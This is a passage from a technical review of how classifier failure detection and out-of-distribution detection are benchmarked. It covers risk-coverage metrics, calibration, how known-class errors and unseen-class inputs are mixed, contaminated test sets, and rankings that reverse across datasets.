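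Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, also object to AURC's extreme weights, because the order of highly confident predictions is often not very meaningful. They propose training classifiers with a version whose weights stop growing above a chosen confidence threshold. A benchmark could use a similar cap, but someone would have to choose the threshold.

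Researchers still use both measures. Sournac and colleagues used AUGRC, while *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of confidence and feature-distance scores, reports AURC and the selective risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%.

### Choosing a method for one threshold

Those fixed coverages also address an objection that applies equally to AURC and AUGRC. A hospital uses one threshold, so it has little reason to care about the average over all of them. In the example with ten predictions, the ranking with errors at 1 and 10 has the same AUGRC as the ranking with errors at 5 and 6. If the detector accepts four predictions, the first ranking lets through one error and the second lets through none. If it accepts seven, the first still lets through one error, but the second lets through two. A hospital that can send only 30% of its scans to a doctor must accept seven of every ten predictions, so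 it should choose the first ranking, even though its AURC is twice as high.

Traub and colleagues accept that selective risk is the right measure for a known threshold, for example to tell a patient how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong. They argue for AUGRC only for developing and comparing methods in general. When an application rules out some coverages, they suggest a partial AUGRC that leaves those out. At a single coverage, methods rank the same under either kind of risk, because generalized risk is selective risk multiplied by that coverage.

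A result at one threshold also depends on the inputs staying the same. Jaeger and colleagues chose thresholds for ConfidNet on held-out CIFAR-100 images to keep selective risk at 15%. The risk stayed close to the target on ordinary test images, but the guarantee began to fail on corrupted ones. Researchers who benchmark at only one threshold should therefore explain how they chose it and remeasure coverage and risk under each shift.

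### Estimating AURC from a finite test set

Two papers can also report different AURCs for the same scores if they calculate AURC differently. Zhou and Van Landeghem's team treats the AURC of a test set as an estimate of the AURC over all the inputs a system might receive. They prove that the usual estimate is generally biased but approaches the true value as the test set grows.

An alternative estimate uses slightly smaller weights. With 100 test inputs, the most confident prediction has a weight of 5.19 in the usual estimate and 4.62 in the alternative, so an error there counts 12% more in the usual estimate. Both estimates approach the same value as the test set grows, but a comparison on a small test set should use the same one for every method.

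Tied scores also cause disagreement, and they are common because many methods give several inputs a confidence of exactly 0 or 1. Jaeger and colleagues found problems in two earlier programs for calculating AURC. One put tied inputs in an arbitrary order, which added noise. The other let the risk drop to zero beyond the strictest threshold, which helped methods that gave their top score to many inputs. *ShiftGuard* avoids the first problem by averaging over all orders of the tied inputs.

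### Calibration is a separate question

Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score don't fully solve the problem of the moving test set. Both depend on accuracy as well as confidence, but they also depend on calibration, which a detector doesn't need.

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy:

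ECE = sum over bins of (share of inputs in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that binned calibration error depends on how researchers choose the bins and can be unreliable on small test sets. The Brier score does not require bins.

The table compares two classifiers on ten images and two classes. The first, from an earlier example, is right on 80% of its inputs and always returns a confidence of 0.80. The second makes the same predictions but returns a confidence of 0.999 when it is right and 0.99 when it is wrong.

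| | Always 0.80 | 0.999 if right, 0.99 if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.20 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Failure AUROC (higher is better) | 50% | 100% |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The overconfident version is worse on every measure that includes calibration. Yet a detector with a threshold of 0.995 would catch all of its errors and accept all of its correct predictions.

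Calibration can also improve without changing the ranking. Temperature scaling, a common correction after training, divides all the logits by one number, chosen on held-out data. Dividing the ape-and-bear logits of 2.0 and 0.6 by two lowers the probability of "ape" from 80% to 67%. The predictions stay the same however many classes there are. With two classes, the order of the softmax scores also stays the same, so failure AUROC, AURC and AUGRC don't change. The order can shift a little when there are more classes.

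Methods that improve calibration during training can change the classifier's predictions, so the methods being compared are again tested on different sets of errors. They can also make confidence worse at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that many popular calibration and OOD detection methods had this effect. They explain that calibration methods often reduce overconfidence by matching average confidence to accuracy, which can bring the scores of correct and wrong predictions closer together.

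A good ranking can help with calibration, though. Zhou and colleagues (2025) build on an earlier proof about a score with a threshold that perfectly separates right from wrong predictions. Giving full confidence to predictions above the threshold, and equal probabilities to all classes for those below it, never increases the binned calibration error. No real score separates predictions perfectly, but the result gives some reason to expect that progress on ranking can also help people who need calibrated probabilities.

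Some users need calibrated probabilities. A doctor who sees "80%" next to a diagnosis will probably take it at face value, and a good AUGRC doesn't make that number accurate. Calibration on familiar images isn't enough either. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight image tasks, including mammograms and retinal photographs, and found that improving calibration under dataset shift often made it worse on familiar data. A benchmark for these users should therefore report calibration separately for familiar and shifted inputs, alongside AUGRC.

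## How should errors on known classes and inputs from unseen classes be combined?

A deployed detector receives inputs from known and unseen classes together, so the number of failures it lets through depends on how common each kind of failure is. In a benchmark, these frequencies depend on the sizes of the test datasets and rarely match what a particular user will see.

### How the mixture picks the winner

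In an invented example, a classifier receives 10,000 images of known classes, some of them corrupted, and labels 9,100 correctly. It also receives 300 images of unseen classes, which it always gets wrong. Two detectors each reject 910 of the correct predictions, but they catch different failures.

| Failures | Number | Detector A catches | Detector B catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ID errors | 600 | 60% (360) | 35% (210) |
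| Errors on corrupted images | 300 | 50% (150) | 40% (120) |
| Unseen-class inputs | 300 | 40% (120) | 95% (285) |
| All | 1,200 | 630 | 615 |

Detector A catches 15 more failures than detector B. If the number of unseen-class inputs doubles and the thresholds stay the same, B catches 900 failures and A catches 750. B overtakes A once there are 328 unseen-class inputs, only 28 more than in the table, so adding one small dataset to a benchmark could change the winner.

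Averaging the three percentages doesn't avoid the problem. It puts B ahead even in the original stream, with 57% to A's 50%, because the average gives the 300 unseen-class inputs as much weight as the 600 plain errors.

Weighting failures by how serious they are changes the ranking in the same way. In the original stream, A misses 570 failures and B misses 585. If a missed unseen-class input counts twice as much as any other missed failure, the totals become 750 for A and 600 for B. The gap of 150 is the same as when the number of unseen-class inputs doubled, because only their number multiplied by their weight matters. Missing an unseen-class input can also be less serious than missing another failure. If a doctor would notice a scan of the wrong organ anyway, missing it might count half as much as an ordinary miss, and A would have the lower total, 480 against 578.

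Needless rejections also matter, although both detectors make the same number of them here. If reviewing a correct prediction is a tenth as bad as missing a failure, rejecting 1,500 more correct predictions than A would erase B's lead of 150.

A user can usually estimate these costs but may know very little about how often unseen classes will turn up. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, therefore use a measure that doesn't depend on the share of unseen-class inputs. Among detectors that accept at least a set share of known-class inputs, they minimize:

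(1 − α) × error rate among accepted known-class inputs + α × share of unseen-class inputs accepted

Here α, between 0 and 1, is the relative weight given to accepting an unseen-class input. Detector A has an error rate of 4.5% and accepts 60% of unseen-class inputs, while B has an error rate of 6.5% and accepts 5%. Doubling the number of unseen-class inputs changes none of these rates. B scores better whenever α is above about 3.4%, so with equal weights of 0.5 it scores much better, even though A catches more failures in the original stream. Someone who expects few unseen-class inputs has to choose a small α, which still requires a guess about the mixture.

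### Separate results for each kind of failure

Reporting each kind of failure separately lets readers weight them by how common and how serious they are in their own application. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) does this for networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes, using nine sets of images from unseen classes. The table shows the share of failures that each score accepted for a ResNet-50 when its threshold accepted 95% of the correct predictions. Lower values are better.

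| Score | ID errors accepted | Unseen-class images accepted (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% |

In these results, the network makes about 190 errors per 1,000 known-class images, and energy accepts about 34 more of them than the baseline does. Energy makes up for these extra errors, and is the better choice, only if there are more than about 420 unseen-class images per 1,000 known-class ones.

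Xia and Bouganis also varied the mixture of known and unseen classes and the penalty for each kind of error. The softmax baseline did best when errors on known classes dominated, and the other scores improved relative to it as unseen classes became more common or errors on them were penalized more heavily. Energy and ViM could clearly beat the baseline on images very unlike the training data, such as textures and tissue slides, but always did worse than the baseline on images similar to the training data.

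Separate AUROCs can also be combined into a single score afterwards. If they all use the same correct predictions for comparison, the AUROC for a mixture of failures is the average of the separate AUROCs, weighted by the number of failures of each kind. With equal numbers of ID errors and unseen-class images, the baseline would have an AUROC of 90.7% and energy 87.1%. The weighted average is less exact for corrupted images, because they add correct predictions as well as errors.

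Jaeger and colleagues separate the two kinds of failure by removing misclassified known-class images from the test on unseen classes. The usual OOD test counts accepting those images as correct, while AURC would count it as an error, making the result for unseen classes harder to interpret. In the example above, the unseen-class test would therefore show only that A catches 40% and B catches 95%. A's better result on ID errors would appear in a separate test, and the reader would still have to combine the two.

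Removing misclassified known-class images doesn't cancel out differences in accuracy. If a test starts with 10,000 known-class and 10,000 unseen-class images, a 95% accurate classifier keeps 9,500 known-class images and a 75% accurate one keeps 7,500. Unseen-class images then make up 51% of the first test and 57% of the second, so the less accurate classifier has a higher AURC even if it ranks the images equally well. Jaeger and colleagues want accuracy to count, but as a result AURC doesn't measure only how well a score detects unseen classes.

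### Adding two scores together

Another approach is to combine a score for ID errors with a score for unseen classes and apply one threshold to the result. Franc and colleagues and Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best way to do this for slightly different objectives and arrived at the same form. It uses two quantities for each input:

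- r, the probability that the classifier is wrong about the input if it comes from a known class
- g, the density of such inputs among unseen classes divided by their density among known classes

The best detector rejects an input when r + w × g is above a threshold, where the weight w reflects the costs and the user's constraints. Here are some invented values with w = 1 and a threshold of 0.25.

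| Image | r | g | r + g | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ape | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | Accept |
| Dark, furry back | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | Reject |
| Meerkat | 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.05 | Reject |
| Odd-looking bear | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | Reject |

The softmax baseline estimates 1 − r and has no information about g, so it would accept the meerkat. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that this can make its decisions arbitrarily bad. In their extreme case, every known class is equally probable for every input, so the highest softmax probability is the same whether or not the input belongs to an unseen class.

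Xia and Bouganis had earlier proposed SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination), which multiplies instead of adding. With S₁ as the highest softmax probability and S₂ as a score for unusual features, its confidence score is:

SIRC = −(1 − S₁) × (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

The first factor is the classifier's doubt, and the second increases it when the features are unusual. Xia and Bouganis set a to the mean of S₂ on known-class data minus three standard deviations, and b to one divided by the standard deviation. The second factor is then 1.05 when S₂ is at its mean, 2 when S₂ is three standard deviations below the mean, and 8.4 when it is five below. With a softmax probability of 95%, the resulting doubts are about 0.05, 0.10 and 0.42. The ranking of most known-class images therefore stays close to the softmax baseline's.

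SIRC can also use softmax entropy in place of S₁. One version combined this entropy with the residual, which measures how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features. On the ResNet-50, this version accepted 54.0% of ID errors and 30.1% of unseen-class images. For every 1,000 known-class images, it accepts about four more ID errors than the softmax baseline. It also accepts a smaller share of unseen-class images, which offsets the extra ID errors once there are about 27 unseen-class images per 1,000 known-class images.

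However, multiplication doesn't help when the classifier has almost no doubt. For a meerkat with a softmax probability of 99.9% and an S₂ five standard deviations below the mean, multiplying gives a doubt of only 0.008, so it still ranks as more certain than an ordinary ape with a softmax probability of 95%. A rule based on the sum r + w × g would reject the meerkat if g were large enough, which helps explain why both theory papers find that SIRC isn't optimal in general.

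Narasimhan and colleagues replace the unknown r and g in the additive rule with existing scores and call the results plug-in estimators. They tested these estimators on equal numbers of known-class and unseen-class images, and weighted accepting an unseen-class image three times as heavily as accepting an ID error. The next table gives the area under the curve of this weighted risk for a network trained on ImageNet; lower is better. The last column replaces the residual with the summed absolute values of the features.

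| Unseen-class images | Softmax baseline | SIRC, residual | Plug-in, residual | Plug-in, feature size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 | 0.337 |
| Scenes (Places) | 0.227 | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.261 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 | 0.270 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 | 0.333 |

The plug-in estimator that used the residual beat the other methods on five of eight sets, but the version that used feature size did worse than the softmax baseline on all eight. The rule is optimal only with the true r and g, and a poor substitute for g can make it perform worse than a rule that ignores g.

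No amount of known-class data can fix this, because g also depends on which unseen classes appear. Franc and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the data, no method trained only on known-class data is guaranteed to get close to the best detector. Their own method also needs unlabelled data from both known and unseen classes, such as inputs recorded during deployment.

Narasimhan and colleagues also tried a version that learns from an unlabelled mixture. On CIFAR-100, it was the best method on five of seven test sets when the unseen-class images in the mixture and the test came from the same dataset. When they came from different datasets, it was best in only three of ten comparisons, even though unseen-class images made up a much larger share of the mixture. Recorded inputs therefore help most when future unseen classes resemble past ones.

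### Two scores with two thresholds

Li and colleagues keep the two scores separate in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (March 2026). Their detector accepts an input only if its OOD score is above one threshold and its score for ID errors is above another. They evaluate it on known-class and unseen-class images together, using two "double scoring" (DS) measures.

DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves on the test set. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted inputs that are correct, with recall, the share of known-class inputs that the detector accepts and the classifier labels correctly. The formula simplifies to:

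F1 = 2 × accepted correct predictions / (accepted inputs + known-class inputs)

DS-AURC extends AURC to two thresholds. Li and colleagues measure coverage over known-class inputs only, but count every accepted unseen-class input as an error in the selective risk. Several pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so DS-AURC takes the lowest risk at each coverage and averages these risks.

Both measures still depend on the mixture. In the first example, detector A has an F1 of 87.3% and B has 87.2%. When the number of unseen-class inputs doubles, A falls to 86.5% while B stays at 87.2%.

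Li and colleagues paired the softmax baseline with each of 18 scores, including SIRC and the plug-in estimators, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and a transformer on ImageNet. The next table compares the baseline alone with the best pair in each column. F1 is in percent (higher is better), and AURC is multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better).

| Test | F1, softmax alone | DS-F1, best pair | AURC, softmax alone | DS-AURC, best pair |
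|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near OOD | 67.4 | 67.7 | 202.6 | 196.5 |
| CIFAR-100, far OOD | 57.0 | 59.2 | 368.1 | 313.1 |
| ImageNet, near OOD | 70.6 | 70.7 | 241.4 | 226.2 |
| ImageNet, far OOD | 79.1 | 79.6 | 98.2 | 77.3 |

The softmax baseline performs well on its own. No other single score had a higher F1 on either near-OOD test, and only one did on ImageNet's far-OOD test. Adding a second score raised F1 by at most 0.3 points on near OOD and 2.1 points on far OOD, though DS-AURC improved more.

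A score that performs poorly alone can still be useful as a second score. Gram, which uses correlations between features, had an AURC of 549 on CIFAR-100's far-OOD test, much worse than the softmax baseline's 368. Combining the two gave 313, the best result in the table for that test. The softmax score can rank the errors on known classes, so the second score only has to remove some of the images from unseen classes.

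The plug-in estimators performed worse here than in their developers' tests. On ImageNet's far-OOD test, the two versions had AURCs of 102 and 103, slightly worse than the baseline's 98. Li and colleagues weight both kinds of failure equally, while Narasimhan and colleagues gave unseen classes three times the weight, which may explain part of the difference. The networks and datasets also differed.

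The theory above shows that a single number can serve both purposes if it is the right combination of r and g, although Li and colleagues argue that a single number can hardly do so. Two thresholds may even be worse than that combination, because they don't limit the sum of r and g. In the table of four images, separate limits of 0.20 on r and g would accept the odd-looking bear, although its sum of 0.30 is above the threshold. Two thresholds are more attractive when nobody knows r and g well enough to add them.

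The new measures also don't fully settle the choice between standard and CutMix training described at the start. With one OOD score and handwritten digits as the unseen classes, the standard network did better on both measures. On the full set of far-OOD images, the standard network had the better DS-AURC with the softmax baseline alone (368 against 427). When Li and colleagues added a score based on the distance to the nearest training images, CutMix did better (312 against 335).

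### Choosing the thresholds without the test set

Li and colleagues prove that double scoring never does worse than single scoring on either measure. This is because a threshold low enough to accept everything has no effect, so a search over pairs of thresholds includes every single-threshold detector. The guarantee would hold even if the second score were random noise. It applies only to the data used to choose the thresholds, and both DS measures use the test labels to choose them.

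The threshold search accounts for little of the gain from adding a useful second score. When Li and colleagues paired the softmax baseline with itself, which adds no information, AURC on CIFAR-100's far-OOD test improved by only 0.5, compared with 55 when they paired it with Gram. But neither number measures what a user would get, because a user has to set the thresholds before seeing the test inputs.

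Li and colleagues tested this in a smaller experiment. They chose thresholds on held-out CIFAR-100 images, with CIFAR-10 as the unseen classes, and then applied those thresholds to CIFAR-100 test images mixed with handwritten digits from MNIST. The second score was ReAct. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Detector | Validation data | Test, thresholds from validation | Test, thresholds chosen on the test set |
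|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax only | 31.5 | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct only | 31.7 | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 33.2 | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Two thresholds were still better than one by 1.1 points after the change of data. This is modest evidence for the method, since it comes from one pair of scores and one change of unseen classes. The loss from setting the thresholds in advance was much larger, with the pair falling from 31.9 to 26.0. That is below the 30.3 that ReAct reached alone with its best threshold. The softmax threshold chosen on validation data was 0.927, while the best one on the test data was 0.371, so the detector rejected many predictions that it should have accepted. The DS-F1 score is 31.9, but a user who has to set the thresholds in advance would get 26.0.

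These F1s also reflect an unusual mixture of known-class and unseen-class images. If the network was about 77% accurate, as in the other CIFAR-100 tests, accepting every image would give an F1 above 50% with equal numbers of each. The best softmax threshold reached 27.2%, so the test must have contained more than three digits for every known-class image. A hospital that expects one unseen-class scan in a hundred can't tell from these F1s which detector would miss fewer failures. It would need to know what share of each kind of failure each detector catches at a threshold set in advance.

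## How far do results depend on the datasets chosen?

If an uncertainty score separates CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 95%, that result applies only to those two datasets. They differ in color, sharpness and cropping as well as subject, and any of these differences could have produced the result. The choice of datasets can therefore determine the outcome of a comparison even when the metric, the classifier and the mixture of inputs stay the same.

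### Known classes among the "unseen" ones

A test on unseen classes relies on its images showing no known classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) checked this for twelve test sets that researchers had used with ImageNet-1K. They inspected 400 random images from each set, ignored the unclear ones, and counted how many showed any of the thousand known classes. The table gives eight of their results.

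| Test set | Images that show a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap came from the class lists. For example, Places includes hayfields and cornfields, and ImageNet has classes for hay and corn. Other overlap came from individual pictures. A photograph of a table knife may also show a plate, which is a known class, and many of the "striped" texture images show zebras.

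A good detector cannot get a perfect result with this much contamination. Suppose a detector rejects every image without a known class and treats the known-class images in Places like any other known-class images. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known-class images, it would accept about 57% of Places, and the benchmark would count all of those as mistakes. Its AUROC would be about 70%.

A weaker classifier can even score better when an outlier image also contains a known class. One test image shows a flying fox, which is an unseen class, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer confidently predicts "orange", so the benchmark counts the image as a missed outlier. A ResNet-50 predicts "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and gets credit for rejecting the image. Benchmark designers have to decide whether "orange" is correct before they can score either network, and not everyone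 would agree that it is, since a user who wants to know the main subject of the picture would prefer a rejection.

When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from four of the test sets, the false positive rate fell for both scores they plotted. It fell more for the Mahalanobis score than for the softmax baseline on every set, so contamination had been hiding some of the difference between them. Contamination also affects failure labels, because benchmarks usually count every prediction on an unseen-class image as wrong, even "zebra" for a picture of a zebra's stripes.

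### How NINCO avoids the overlap

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built a cleaner test set, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They took candidate classes from existing datasets and websites and checked each definition against the ImageNet classes. They rejected Sumatran orangutans because ImageNet has an "orangutan" class, even though that class's Latin name refers only to the Bornean species. Northern elephant seals would be acceptable, because ImageNet's sea lion class doesn't cover them.

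The three researchers inspected every image themselves instead of hiring annotators. They removed any image in which a known object was even partly visible, along with ambiguous images and those showing only an animal's tracks or remains. To help them remember a thousand classes, they displayed a vision transformer's five most likely labels next to each image. This may have made them slightly more likely to overlook objects that the transformer also missed.

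NINCO's 64 classes let researchers see where a detector fails. The best combination on the dataset was the Mahalanobis score with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. At a threshold that accepted 95% of known-class images, it accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often classified as sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it classified as bagels. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for each class as well as the average.

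They also provide 17 synthetic "unit tests", each with 400 simple images that any good detector should reject, such as plain black ones. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. With a ConvNeXt network, the Mahalanobis score and ViM accepted every black, white and gray image, while the softmax baseline rejected them all. The Mahalanobis score and ViM each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. These failures matter in practice because a blocked or broken camera can produce such images. A benchmark made only of natural photographs would not reveal them.

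NINCO is still in use. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists it among its datasets, next to ImageNet-OOD.

### One class too many

A test set can contain none of the known classes and still differ from the in-distribution data in a way that makes detection easy. In *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, McNamara (2026) found an extreme case in which a mistaken class count produced most of the apparent success.

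Evidential methods assign each class a non-negative amount of evidence. Adding 1 to each amount and summing over the K classes gives the total strength S. The uncertainty score, called vacuity, is K/S. With four classes and 12 units of evidence, S is 16 and vacuity is 4/16, or 0.25. If a program counts five classes but leaves S unchanged, vacuity rises to 5/16, or 0.31, although the model's output is the same.

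Counting the wrong number of classes doesn't change the AUROC if the program does it for every input, because the ranking stays the same, but it can if the program does it only for the OOD set. Suppose three in-distribution inputs have vacuities of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24, and three OOD inputs have the same values. The AUROC is 50%, as it should be when the scores don't differ. If the program counts five classes instead of four for the OOD inputs, it multiplies their vacuities by 1.25, giving 0.25, 0.275 and 0.30. These are all higher than the in-distribution vacuities, so the AUROC rises to 100%.

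McNamara found this mismatch in the published code for the IB-EDL method. The code tests language models on multiple-choice questions, using four-option questions from one dataset as familiar inputs. It scores questions from two other datasets, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, as if they had five options, although 99.5% of them have four. The setting seems to have come from an earlier project's code and also appears in a later project's code.

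McNamara fine-tuned Llama3-8B and scored its answers with both class counts. The table gives the AUROCs from her reimplementation, in which she kept the predictions and evidence fixed and changed only the K in K/S.

| OOD questions | Standard method, K = 5 | Standard method, K = 4 | IB-EDL, K = 5 | IB-EDL, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.840 | 0.494 | 0.972 | 0.545 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.859 | 0.581 | 0.976 | 0.631 |
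| MMLU mathematics | 0.952 | 0.898 | 0.939 | 0.723 |

With the correct class count, vacuity barely separates ARC-Easy from the familiar questions. In the published code, where the fifth class also changes the evidence, correcting the count lowered the standard method's AUROC on ARC-Easy from 0.855 to 0.546. The wrong count also hid a real difference between the datasets. IB-EDL detects mathematics questions better than ARC-Easy questions with the correct count, but slightly worse with the wrong one.

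McNamara argues that the error doesn't distort comparisons between methods within a paper, because it applies to every method equally. Her results only partly support this. IB-EDL stays ahead of the standard method on both ARC sets after the correction, but its lead on ARC-Easy shrinks from 13 points to 5. Multiplying by 1.25 has a larger effect on a method whose vacuities are close together, so the same error can help one method more than another.

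Image classifiers largely avoid this problem because a network trained on ten classes returns ten outputs for any image. But they have other shortcuts, such as traces of resizing in only one of the two datasets.

### OpenOOD and the line between near and far

Standard test sets can remove some of these problems. Yang, Wang and colleagues released OpenOOD in 2022 to make comparisons of OOD detection methods fairer. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended it to ImageNet and compared about 40 methods.

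The first version had a serious flaw in how it tested methods that train on example outliers. The classes of those outliers overlapped with the classes in the test, so these methods were partly solving an ordinary classification problem. Version 1.5 keeps the outlier classes for training, tuning and testing separate. For the CIFAR-10 benchmark, it also removes 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 Places images that overlap with known classes. It leaves out two older sets of resized images because obvious artifacts made them trivial to detect.

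OpenOOD divides unseen classes into near and far groups. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues grouped them by the content of the images, so the objects in CIFAR-100 are near and handwritten digits are far. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for this, so they grouped its test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. They put SSB-hard and NINCO in the near group because detectors did poorly on them. The finding that near OOD is harder on ImageNet therefore follows from how they chose the groups.

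Contamination may explain some of that difficulty. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known classes in 41.6% of the SSB-hard images they inspected. If OpenOOD's version has a similar share, and those images score like ordinary known-class images, a perfect detector would reach an AUROC of only about 79% on SSB-hard. With 100% on NINCO, it would average about 90% over the near group. Part of the gap between near and far results would then come from labelling errors that a better detector could not fix.

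OpenOOD has gained methods since then, but it still uses the same five test sets as unseen classes for ImageNet. GitPedia's *OpenOOD* page, an automatic copy of the project's GitHub page from June 2026, lists more than 60 methods, but the latest release is still version 1.5 from June 2023. The longer developers compare their methods on these sets, the more likely the leading methods are to suit these sets in particular.

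### Rankings that reverse

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues tested how stable the ranking of popular scores was in *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021). They trained networks of one design on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or house numbers and tested them on seven OOD datasets, leaving 16 dataset pairs after excluding those with overlapping classes. They compared the softmax baseline, the Mahalanobis score and ODIN, which adjusts the input slightly and divides the logits by a temperature before taking the highest softmax probability. They did not use OOD images to tune any of the scores.

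| Comparison of AUROCs | All training data | One tenth of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats the softmax baseline | 14 of 16 pairs | 13 of 16 pairs |
| Mahalanobis beats the softmax baseline | 14 of 16 pairs | 7 of 16 pairs |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 of 16 pairs | 3 of 16 pairs |

Compared with ODIN and the baseline, the Mahalanobis score looks best with all the training data but worst with a tenth of it. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the change to the score's covariance matrix, which takes many images to estimate well. Their claim that no method is inherently better is less convincing for ODIN and the baseline, since ODIN beat the baseline on most dataset pairs in both settings.

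Two small artificial datasets show why such reversals can happen even in a correctly run experiment. Each has two known classes in a plane, and a linear classifier and a nearest-example classifier both label them perfectly. In the first dataset, the OOD points are far from both the training data and the decision boundary. The linear classifier is very confident about them, so its softmax score has an AUROC of 0%, while distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 100%.

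In the second case, the OOD points lie close to the decision boundary and right beside a few unusual training points. The softmax score now reaches 100%, because confidence is low near the boundary. The distance score falls to 32.5%, because being near the unusual training points makes the OOD points seem in-distribution.

In the OpenOOD results, the rankings of newer scores also reverse between datasets. The next table gives AUROCs, in percent, for separating known from unseen classes. KNN scores an image by its distance to nearby training images in feature space.

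| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| KNN | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 93.5 | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| GradNorm | 54.9 | 57.6 | 73.0 | 90.3 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

On far OOD, ASH is 12 points behind the baseline for CIFAR-10 but 10 points ahead for ImageNet. The larger network used for ImageNet can't fully explain this difference, because ASH is still almost 4 points ahead on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, where Zhang and colleagues used the same type of network as for CIFAR-10. With the same ImageNet network, KNN and ViM beat the baseline on far OOD but trail it on near OOD.

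Rankings change between datasets in OpenOOD, much as they did in FD-Shifts, even though OpenOOD tests all the methods under one protocol. Zhang and colleagues partly blame the lack of a clear winner on inconsistent evaluation in earlier papers. That inconsistency may have led developers to tune their methods to different datasets.

### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the internet?

All these tests assume that we know what the classifier learned from. This is harder to know for vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn to match images with text from internet-scale collections that their developers may not disclose. To use one as a classifier, a person writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of an ape". The model turns the image and each prompt into lists of numbers and picks the prompt whose list is most similar to the image's. Dividing the similarities by a temperature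 and applying softmax gives probabilities.

The known classes are therefore the ones the user writes prompts for. Suppose a meerkat photograph has a similarity of 0.22 with the ape prompt and 0.20 with the bear prompt. With a temperature of 0.01, the model gives "ape" a probability of 88%. If the user adds a meerkat prompt with a similarity of 0.29, the model gives "meerkat" a probability of 99.9%. The new prompt makes meerkat a known class without retraining, although the model may have seen thousands of meerkats in training while the class still counted as unseen.

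A confidence score can have its own training distribution. Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, fit a Gaussian to the image features of each class, using as few as ten labelled images per class. Their confidence score averages the highest probability from the prompts and a measure of how well the image fits the Gaussian for the predicted class. The method assumes the labelled images come from the same source as the test images. For this score, "in-distribution" means similar to the labelled images, regardless of the underlying model's training data.

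Lin and colleagues report that their method detects errors with an AUROC 4% to 23% higher than the next best method's on five datasets. The reference images always came from the training split of the dataset they tested on, which favors their method. They also report that the method tolerates moderate differences between the reference and test images, but a user whose images differ more may not get the same gain.

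Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report a larger difference in *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning*. A small network trained to predict a vision-language model's errors worked well on photographs of lynxes, but on cartoon lynxes it gave high uncertainty whether the model was right or wrong. The cartoons were unfamiliar to the small network, though not necessarily to the vision-language model.

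Their own method keeps updating its description of the image features as unlabelled test images arrive. This could help when the inputs change, but it can also make the score for one image depend on the images before it. A benchmark for such a method has to specify the order and mixture of the test images as well as the datasets.

"Out of distribution" can therefore mean several things for a pretrained model. McNamara asks whether a question with five options also counts as out of distribution for a language model fine-tuned on questions with four.

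| What is unfamiliar | Example | What a tester has to know |
|---|---|---|
| The class is not among the prompts | A meerkat, with prompts only for apes and bears | The prompts |
| The image is unlike those used to fit the confidence score | A cartoon lynx, after fitting on photographs | The data used for the score |
| The task has a different format | Five answer options, after fine-tuning with four | The fine-tuning data |
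| Nothing similar was in the pretraining data | Often impossible to say | The full pretraining data |

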